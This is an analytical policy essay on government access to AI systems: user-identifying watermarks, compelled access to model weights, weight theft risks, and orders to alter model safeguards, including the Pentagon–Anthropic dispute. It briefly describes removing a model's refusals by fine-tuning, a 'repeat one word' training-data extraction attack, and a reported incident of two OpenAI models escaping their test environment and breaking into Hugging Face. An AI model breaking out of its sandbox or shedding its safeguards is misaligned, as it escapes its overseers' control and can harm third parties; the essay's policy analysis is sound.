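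A label can describe the AI system without identifying the person who used it. WITNESS itself proposes this in its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026), which would make information about tools, models and edits compulsory but protect anything that could be traced to an individual. The final EU code partly takes this approach. It encourages companies to add richer metadata without privacy-sensitive information, and to store any personal data separately if that data is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

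This protects well against a stranger reading a user's name off a picture, but less well against a government with a disclosure order, because the company may have a table showing which account received each numbered item. In the United States, police might need only a subpoena to learn the customer's name, since they would not be asking for the conversation. The number would also solve the problem of a vague request, because it identifies one item.

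A company that already stores its users' pictures gains little from the table, since it could search for the picture itself. The table matters more after a user deletes a chat. If the company deletes the table entry at the same time, a random item number can no longer be linked to the user. But if the watermark contains the user's own number, a copy of the picture that somebody else saved can still identify the user for as long as the company keeps the account. Companies should therefore avoid putting user numbers in watermarks, and should delete the link between an item and an account when they delete the chat.

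A government could try to prevent that deletion. Under UK law, a retention notice might do this if chatbot companies count as operators, because a table of item numbers and accounts would probably count as metadata. The labelling laws would make such a notice more useful by putting the numbers into circulation.

### An anonymous satire and an abusive deepfake

Suppose a man in Lucknow anonymously posts an AI-generated video of a state minister falling into a pothole the minister had promised to fix. India's labelling rules cover the video if it looks real, but not if it is an obvious cartoon. If it looks real and is likely to deceive people, it is unlawful. The rules require companies to warn users that, after such a violation, their identity may be disclosed "in accordance with applicable law" to a victim who complains.

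The minister could claim to be that victim. WITNESS objects that the rule does not require the company to notify the user first or provide any way to contest the disclosure, and says a court should decide instead. That seems right, because a company should not decide whether a realistic joke is deceptive when doing so could mean giving a politician the name of a critic.

EU law would still require a hidden mark in the video, but the mark would not have to name the man. Article 50, as reproduced by Certifico, also relaxes the visible labelling of evidently satirical deepfakes so that the label does not spoil the work. WITNESS opposes fully exempting satire from disclosure. This is consistent with its position on privacy, because viewers can learn that AI made the video without learning who asked for it. The man would still depend on the courts to refuse a bad disclosure order.

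Suppose a boy makes a fake nude picture of a classmate and sends it round the school. She has a strong interest in finding out who made it, and under India's rule she might learn his name sooner than through a court. If he used a large service that stores its outputs, a court order could also identify him. But large services usually try to block such pictures, so he may well have used a "nudifier" app or a downloaded model. The EU is banning nudifier apps from December 2026, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

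Marking is harder to ensure when people download a model and run it themselves. WITNESS wanted developers of open-weight models to build in marking during training, and hosting sites to preserve it, because a person using such a model informally has no duty to mark its outputs. The final EU code instead softened its requirements for model-level marking. California will go further from 1 January 2027, when hosting platforms must not knowingly offer generative AI systems that lack the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). That should make unmarked models harder to find, but it will not affect copies that people already have, and someone with the weights may be able to remove the marking.

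So putting user numbers in watermarks would expose the satirist who trusted a popular service, while the boy could avoid them by choosing another tool. Police would often have a better way to find him, which is to ask each classmate where the picture came from and trace it back from phone to phone.

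## Can a government demand a model's weights?

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a company give it access to a model's weights, to check the company's compliance and the model's risks. It can't use this power to investigate the model's users. American law has no close equivalent, although a Senate bill would create one, and a Korean War statute might be broad enough to allow such a demand.

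Officials might want any of four kinds of access:

| Kind of access | What officials can do | What it is for | Where the weights are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Querying the model | Send prompts and read the replies | Testing what the model will help with | On the company's machines |
| Inspecting the weights on the company's premises | Study, run and alter the model under supervision | Looking for hidden behaviour, or testing the model without its refusals | On the company's machines |
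| Receiving a copy | Anything they like | Tests they want to hide from the company, or using the model themselves | With the company and the government |
| Seizing weights from a suspect | Take or copy the suspect's drive | Proving a theft, or examining a tool used in a crime | In a police evidence store |

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chatbot could help somebody grow anthrax. If she can only query it, she may learn only that it refuses to answer. But someone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing. In 2023 researchers trained the refusals out of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. With access to the weights, the regulator can run similar training on the company's machines and then ask her questions again.

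### Why weights make poor evidence about a user

A model's weights contain no archive of conversations, so a detective who wants to know what someone asked ChatGPT should request that person's log. Weights do hold some memorised passages of training text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 samples that seemed likely to contain memorised training text, and confirmed that 604 did. Some of these included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes began producing passages from its training data instead, and about $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 of them.

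These experiments show that private text can leak out of a model, but they don't give police a way to look up a particular person's text. The researchers collected whatever the model produced and then checked it against other sources. A detective usually has nothing to check it against, so he could not tell a memorised confession from an invented one. Even a genuine passage would probably lack an account name and a date.

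Weights would not be much better for confirming a chat that the detective had found elsewhere. Michael Duan and colleagues tested several methods of telling whether a text was in a model's training data, and reported in 2024 that most barely beat random guessing. Models also memorise text more readily when it appears many times in the training data, and one man's question about his dog probably appears once, if at all. If he asked it last week, it can't be in the training data of a model finished last year.

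### The EU's power to inspect models

The EU's *AI Act* regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and can begin by demanding information under Article 91. Companies that don't respond or that mislead the office face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

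If that information is not enough to judge whether a company is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from one of the most capable models. *Article 92* lets the European Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

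The rules for carrying out Article 92 mention weights, although the article itself doesn't. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists "access to model weights" among the things the Commission may request, and allows it to ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Act gives access to the model, and the weights are most of what a model is, so a company's objection that these rules go beyond the Act looks weak.

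The EU's power to inspect AI models is law. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The detailed rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

It is less clear whether the Commission could demand a copy. The rules require access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" and mention the company's hosting infrastructure, which suggests that inspectors would work on the company's machines. But if some employees can download the weights, the Commission could argue that it is entitled to do the same. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. A company that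 stopped this would be better protected against theft and have a better argument against handing over a copy.

The Commission can also make a company switch off logging of what the inspectors do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This is presumably because a company could learn the test questions from its logs and train its next model to pass. But companies also use logs to catch people stealing weights. It would be safer for an independent party to keep a sealed log and open it only if weights were stolen.

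### What Congress has proposed

In the United States, government access before a model's release is voluntary. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre announced agreements with several leading developers, according to the accounting firm EY. In June the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order does not mention weights, and it rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence for new models. In September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

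The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the largest models to give the Secretary of Energy whatever a new testing programme needed. This could include "model weights or other adjustable parameters". A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

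The Secretary could also ask for the data used to train a model, which could reveal far more about users than the weights. Because many chatbot companies train on consumer chats, such a request might give the government millions of conversations without a warrant. The bill contains no rule against passing this data to the police. Congress should add one, and could do so easily.

Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote in mid-September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The House speaker had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before the November elections.

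Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed using private inspectors to check the companies instead. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would license these inspectors, and the largest developers would have to hire them. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the inspectors would have "access to unredacted materials, records, and assessments at any time". If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

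It is unclear whether "materials" includes weights. The bill's opening sections treat weights mainly as something to protect. Developers would have to explain how they secure unpublished weights, and unauthorised access to them would count as a "critical safety incident". OpenAI supports the proposal, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The House sent the bill to two committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

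Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block a release without holding the weights.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers in an executive order, since rescinded, that required AI companies to report on their training, safety tests and model weights. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) contrasts that order with the Act's much stronger powers of compulsion.

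Those stronger powers let the president make companies accept contracts and let him allocate "materials, services, and facilities". He may allocate them "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary for national defence. The government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

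In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the company had until that Friday to agree. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by then and chosen to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, so it did not test whether the government could demand a copy of the weights.

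If the government demanded a copy, Anthropic could argue that it sells access to Claude but has never sold the weights. By default, the Act's regulations let companies reject priority orders for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". The government could reply that the weights already exist, so it would only be redirecting them.

Both arguments are reasonable. Rozenshtein thinks the government has its strongest case when it wants an existing product, and a weaker one when it wants something new, such as a retrained model. A copy of the weights falls between the two. Courts are reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague statutes. The extension of the Act in force during the dispute ran only through September 2026, so any new order would depend on Congress having renewed it.

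### Search warrants

Existing law probably lets police with a warrant seize weights from a thief. Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows warrants for evidence, stolen goods and property used in a crime, and its definition of property includes "information". If a Google engineer took home a drive containing Gemini's weights, the FBI could get a warrant for the drive. The FBI could then confirm that the file was identical to Google's by comparing digital fingerprints, without running the model.

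A warrant for an AI company's own weights is a harder case. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that police may search the premises of someone they don't suspect, but they still need probable cause to believe they will find evidence there. Weights might count as evidence if the crime concerned the model. For example, Florida prosecutors investigating what ChatGPT told the Florida State University gunman might want to see how the same version usually answered such questions. That use of a warrant is untested, and a judge might reasonably prefer to have OpenAI preserve that version and let experts query it.

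Other countries' powers are also uncertain. Australian agencies, for instance, can demand "technical information", but a court might not interpret that term to include an entire model.

### A stolen key and a stolen model

The cryptographers worried that thieves would steal the keys that governments kept for reading people's messages. A government's copy of a model would be a similar target, but the consequences of a theft would differ:

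| | Stolen escrow key | Stolen weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the thief gains | Messages encrypted under that key | A working model |
| What else the thief needs | The encrypted messages | Enough computing power to run the model |
| Can the owner limit the damage? | A new key protects later messages | The thief's copy keeps working whatever the owner does |
| Can the thief alter it usefully? | No | Yes, for example by removing refusals |
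| Who is most exposed | People whose messages the key opens | The developer, and anyone the thief attacks with the model |

Model weights are hard to recall once they leak. In 2023, Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded them.

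In some ways, though, a stolen key is worse than stolen weights. Replacing the key doesn't protect messages that a thief has already recorded, and an old message about an affair or an illness can still ruin someone's life ten years later. Stolen weights give a thief little advantage once anyone can download an equally capable model. But a few months with a model that is unusually good at hacking could be enough to do serious damage.

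Weights are also much bigger than keys. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, which makes a one-terabyte file. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold it to one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to send the file out. An encryption key is only a few dozen bytes, so sending it would take less than a second. But the company loses this protection if it has to put the weights on a drive for the government, because a thief could carry a terabyte drive away in a pocket.

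### How well can anyone protect weights?

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied the problem for the research organisation RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, as a summary by the security company Irregular, Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, recounts. The study defined five security levels by the attackers that each should keep out:

1. Amateurs.
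2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal gangs and dishonest insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable states.
5. Those states' highest-priority operations.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn the fifth level into requirements for data centres. It describes a system that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions". IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach this level, which suggests that companies have not reached it yet.

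Nevo and colleagues also recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. A law that required a copy for the government would go against this advice by putting the weights on more systems. If a company's security reached level 4 but the ministry holding its copy reached only level 2, thieves would target the ministry.

A government could sometimes keep model weights more secure than a company would. The US Energy Department, for example, guards nuclear weapons designs and may well be better at keeping secrets than a start-up. However, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't set a security level for the weights the department would receive.

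Each additional holder also adds to the risk of theft, and other governments would probably want their own copies. Suppose a company and five governments each hold a copy, and each has a 1% chance a year (an invented figure) of having it stolen, independent of the others. The chance of at least one theft within five years is about 26%, compared with about 5% if only the company holds the weights.

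### The case for compelled access

Under voluntary testing, the company decides who tests its model, how, and for how long. A company in a hurry to release a product has a reason to cut short the tests most likely to embarrass it. In their September letter, Hawley and Blumenthal argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", and cited recent incidents in which AI agents hacked into public websites.

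In an incident disclosed in July 2026, two OpenAI models went beyond their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the *AI Act* through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). After further problems with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

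To investigate such an incident, officials would first need the logs, which show what the models did. The weights would help them find out whether the model tends to behave this way. Investigators could run the same version through similar situations hundreds of times and study what happened inside it. If they couldn't do this, they would have to trust the company's account.

Two groups that campaign about AI risk support compelled access. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the EU's procedures for inspecting models. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an essay published by the research institute MIRI, called the Senate bill "an exciting step" but noted a few small problems.

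The arguments for compelled access are strong, but nearly all of them support only inspection, because a government doesn't usually need its own copy of a model to find out whether the model is dangerous.

### Inspecting a model without taking a copy

An inspection could work roughly like this:

1. The company gives the regulator a digital fingerprint of the weights. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
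2. Inspectors go to a secure room at the company, compute the fingerprint of the file there, and check that the two match.
3. They run their own tests on isolated machines, which could include training out the model's refusals.
4. They take away their results, and the company deletes the altered versions.
5. The company's public servers prove, by the kind of attestation that private inference uses, that they run weights with the same fingerprint. Otherwise the company could show inspectors a safer model than the one it sells.

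For an incident, a regulator or court could add a preservation order that stopped the company from deleting the version involved.

Inspectors might still leave with valuable secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. The EU's rules therefore require outside experts to keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols.

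A government's argument for getting a copy of the weights is strongest when its tests are secret. A nuclear weapons laboratory, for example, may not want to show a company which questions it asks. Cleared staff could instead run the tests at the company, or the model could run at a government site inside protected hardware that lets officials query it but not copy the weights. With the second option, the company would still have to trust the government not to try an attack like TEE.fail.

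Two AI companies already give outside evaluators access voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

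These arrangements suggest that close inspection is practical, which makes it harder for companies to argue that a regulator's visit would be unworkable. But a company that agrees to inspections can withdraw its consent, perhaps just when the findings become embarrassing. A legal duty to admit inspectors would prevent that without requiring a copy of the weights to leave the company's premises.

### When the weights are already public

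If a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can download them like anyone else. She doesn't need an order to do this, or to remove the model's refusals, run secret tests on her own machines and keep the copy for as long as she likes.

She might still need an order for the training data, the developer's own safety tests, or unreleased versions of the model. Inspecting a model after publication is also too late to stop people from downloading it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would therefore treat publishing the weights as a release and forbid it until the developer had complied with the government's requests. The EU could order a developer to withdraw a published model from the market, but the order would not delete the copies on other people's computers.

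## Can a provider be ordered to remove or change a model's safeguards?

No known court ruling settles whether a government can make an AI company remove or change a model's safeguards. Lawful access laws exist to obtain information about suspects, so most are poorly suited to ordering such changes. But some give agencies broad powers to demand technical help, and much depends on whether an agency wants the model changed for its own use, for one suspect or for everyone.

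### Three demands in one fraud investigation

Suppose detectives in Sydney are investigating a gang that phones pensioners, pretends to be their bank and talks them into moving their savings to a "safe" account. One suspect uses a commercial chatbot. It has translated letters for him, but it refuses to write scripts for the calls. The detectives might ask the company for any of these:

- An agency version. The detectives want hundreds of realistic scam calls to test a bank's fraud alarms, and the ordinary chatbot won't write them. The company would give them a version with fewer refusals for their own use.
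- A hidden change for the suspect. The next time he asked for a script, the chatbot would write it and casually ask which account the money should go to. Everybody else would get the ordinary chatbot.
- A change for all users. The detectives don't know who else is in the gang, so the chatbot would write scripts for anyone who asked, and put the same question to all of them.

The agency version is the easiest to defend, because it doesn't change the suspect's chatbot or anyone else's. The hidden change would turn the chatbot into something like an undercover informant. Police do use informants, but the gang might read the script to a real pensioner that afternoon. A defence lawyer would argue that the police had encouraged the crime and shaped half of the conversation they were using as evidence.

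Removing the safeguard for all users to catch a few fraudsters would let every fraudster with an account use the model to write scams. A judge would be very unlikely to find that proportionate.

### Apple and the San Bernardino phone

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software. In December 2015 a married couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and police killed them both the same day. The FBI had a warrant to search the husband's work iPhone and the consent of the county that owned it, but nobody knew the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

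On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to give the FBI "reasonable technical assistance". Apple had to stop the phone from erasing itself, remove the delays between passcode guesses, and let the FBI enter guesses by computer instead of by hand. Pym suggested software that would run only on this phone and that Apple could keep on its premises. Apple could propose another method, or object that the order was unreasonably burdensome.

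Pym used the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their work. The Act fills gaps, so a court can't use it to override a statute that already deals with the matter. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on it to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled by a suspected gambling operation. The Court considered three things, and Apple and the government disagreed about all of them:

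- How close the company was to the crime. The gamblers had been using the phone company's lines, whereas Apple said it had merely sold somebody a phone. The government replied that the phone would run only software that Apple had signed, so Apple still controlled it.
- How heavy the burden was. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It was more worried about having to do it again and again, since the Manhattan district attorney alone had 175 phones he couldn't open. The government thought this a small burden for such a rich company, especially one that had designed the obstacle itself.
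- Whether the government needed the help. The FBI said that only Apple could get it into the phone.

Apple also argued that Congress had debated such duties for years without imposing them, so a judge should not impose them. On free speech, it argued that code is speech and that the order would force its engineers to write and sign software they considered dangerous. The government answered that the order concerned what the software did and that nobody would take it for Apple's opinion, which seems a fair answer for code that switches off a timer.

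Two weeks after Pym's order, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, accepted the argument about Congress and refused a similar request about a drug dealer's iPhone. His decision did not bind judges in California, and no higher court ruled on either case. The day before Pym's hearing in March, the government said that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case. In Brooklyn, somebody supplied the passcode while the government was appealing.

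In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had been slow to ask all of its own specialists for help unlocking the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. When the government went to court to compel Apple's help, an outside company working with the FBI had almost finished developing a way to unlock the phone. This gives judges a reason to question an agency's claim that only the company can help.

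### How the Apple arguments would apply to a chatbot

No court has applied these tests to a model's safeguards, so we can only infer how they would apply. An AI company would find it harder than Apple to argue that it was remote from the crime, because the suspect would be using its servers at the time, much as the gamblers used the phone lines. The burden on the company would depend on whether it already had a version of the model with fewer refusals. It would be difficult to show that the hidden change was necessary, because detectives can read the suspect's saved chats with a warrant, and an undercover officer can ask him about bank accounts.

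An AI company ordered to alter its chatbot would have a stronger speech argument than Apple had, because the chatbot would send the suspect messages under the company's name that the company had trained it not to write. Apple's software would have silently removed a limit.

A 2003 decision by a federal appeals court in California might also help the company. The FBI had used a car's built-in emergency phone system to listen to people inside the car, which stopped the emergency service from working. The court held that this violated the federal wiretap law, which requires that a company's help cause only "a minimum of interference" with its service. An order that let a chatbot keep answering the suspect's ordinary questions would interfere less, but one that made it give him deliberately false answers might break the rule.

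The All Writs Act would be of little use for ordering a provider to build a version of its model with different safeguards for an agency, or to change the safeguards for all users. An order under the Act has to help a court with something already within its power, such as carrying out a particular warrant, and a general tool for a police fraud squad doesn't do that.

### Is a refusal an "electronic protection"?

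Australian agencies can ask for more kinds of assistance, and fraud is a serious enough offence to qualify. Under the Assistance and Access Act, "electronic protection" includes authentication and encryption, which control who can get at information. A trained refusal withholds certain answers from everyone. A court would therefore probably decide that a refusal is not an electronic protection, although the definition is open-ended and there is no published decision on the question.

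A check on who may open an account is authentication. A filter that blocks some answers for the public but not for approved organisations is a borderline case, since it depends partly on who is asking. All of this is inference from the wording.

An AI company might actually want its refusals to count as electronic protections:

| | If a refusal is an electronic protection | If it isn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
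| Which item on the Act's list an agency would use | Removing electronic protection | Modifying any characteristic of a service |
| Can a capability notice make the company develop the ability to remove it? | No | Possibly |
| Does the ban on systemic weaknesses apply? | Yes | Probably not |

If a refusal falls outside the definition, the company can't rely on the Act's best-known safeguard. It could still object that the notice was unreasonable or disproportionate. That objection should be enough to defeat a notice requiring a change that affects all users, but the official who issues the notice initially judges whether it is reasonable and proportionate.

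### A hidden change for one user

Even if refusals count as electronic protections, the main part of the Australian ban would probably not cover a hidden change for one suspect. The company would introduce the weakness only into the service as that person uses it, and the Act does not treat such a weakness as systemic.

The Act's extra protection for other people's information might still apply. Changing how the chatbot answers one man doesn't expose other users' chats. But if the chatbot also wrote him a convincing copy of a bank's login page, he could use it to steal pensioners' passwords. The pensioners' lawyers could then argue that the change had put their clients' information at risk. That argument fits the Act's wording, though the drafters were presumably thinking of hackers who exploit a weakened product.

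The hidden change also involves deception, which the Act's item on concealing covert work doesn't cover. An agency might instead rely on the Act's broader item on modifying a service. GCHQ's idea of silently adding police to an encrypted chat raised a similar objection about deceiving users, although the police would only have listened in.

### UK and Canadian wording

The UK has no ban on systemic weaknesses, but its capability notices concern help with warrants. The *Investigatory Powers Act* refers to removing electronic protection that a company has applied "to any communications or data". Encryption fits that description, but a model's refusal doesn't seem to, because it affects what the model will say next rather than who can read its past output.

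British police might have more success with an equipment interference warrant, which lets them interfere with equipment to obtain communications or other information. If a chatbot company counts as a telecommunications operator, it may have to help. Secretly changing the chatbot to get a suspect to name a bank account is arguably a way of obtaining information by interfering with equipment. British rules on undercover informants would not cover the chatbot, because they apply to a "person", which a chatbot is not.

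In Britain, a national security notice is the most plausible way to get an agency version of a model. It can require a company to provide services that help an intelligence agency do its work. GCHQ might use one to get a model that doesn't refuse to analyse malware, but a fraud squad normally couldn't, because a telephone scam is rarely a threat to national security.

Canada's Bill C-22 fits even less well, because its stated purpose is access to information. But Canadian judges already have two powers in the Criminal Code that might cover a hidden change. A general warrant can authorise almost any investigative technique that would otherwise be an unreasonable search, and an assistance order can require a person to help carry it out. It is unknown whether a judge would use these powers to alter a chatbot.

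### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

The best-known attempt to make an AI company give up its restrictions began as a contract negotiation. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using a special version of Claude called Claude Gov since March 2025. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

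In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

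Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the terms. If it did not, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience", while accepting that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

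On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred the military's contractors from doing any business with it. The formal label followed in early March. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed it, one of his under secretaries was still sending Anthropic draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

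Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misapplied one of the statutes. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

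The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September. It upheld the label under the second statute by two votes to one, and the majority found the label reasonable given Anthropic's refusal, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

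The judges disagreed largely about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority looked at what the company does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant saboteurs who act by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the department finds unreasonable.

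On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case.

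### A customer's terms and a legal order

The Pentagon wanted a product for its own use. It was not using a lawful access power, under which a company can be ordered to help investigate somebody else. A company can normally refuse a customer and lose the sale, but it breaks the law if it refuses a valid order.

The government has a good argument for buying from someone else. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute think tank, says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. An army can reasonably decide not to depend on a product whose maker might object to how it is used, but that doesn't explain why a defence contractor's accountants should be forbidden to use Claude for invoices.

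The threats made the distinction less clear. An order under the Defense Production Act would have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude, and the label made the consequences of refusing far worse than losing a contract. If the appeals court's ruling stands, an American agency may not need a lawful access order to get a company to loosen its restrictions, at least if the company does a lot of government business.

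The two bans in Claude Gov's terms were also purely contractual, so the dispute had less to do with the model's refusals than much of the argument about it suggested. Anthropic could not enforce the bans by technical means, see the department's prompts, or alter a model once the department was running it. The district court describes one earlier problem with actual refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this without an order.

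### Versions with different safeguards already exist

Apple could say that the software the FBI wanted did not exist, but an AI company may not be able to. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

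Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced earlier versions of both models and described Mythos as Fable "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". When someone asked Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, an older, less capable model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic could not credibly tell a judge that it is impossible to run one model with different safeguards for different customers. It would have a better argument that it does not already have the particular version an agency wants. Mythos is for security and biomedical work, for example, but it may still refuse to write scripts for scamming pensioners. If a refusal comes from training rather than from a filter, the company would have to retrain and retest the model, which might take weeks.

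The existing versions could also make an order easier to issue in Australia. An agency needs the Attorney-General's approval to make a company build something new, but a police chief alone can issue a notice that relies on an ability the company already has. A company that switches safeguards off for approved customers arguably already has the ability to do so for police. In practice, the Sydney detectives would probably apply for access like any other customer.

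Governments have also pressed for stricter safeguards. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Newsday reported that Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations that the federal government had approved. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

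Export controls, which are also not a lawful access power, produced a change for all users in less than three weeks. A government that can take a product off the market has a great deal of influence over its safeguards, regardless of what surveillance statutes allow.

### Could anyone keep an altered model contained?

An agency version is only as secure as the accounts that can access it. Suppose, for illustration, that each officer's login has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, independent of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 2% with 20 users and over 99% with 5,000.

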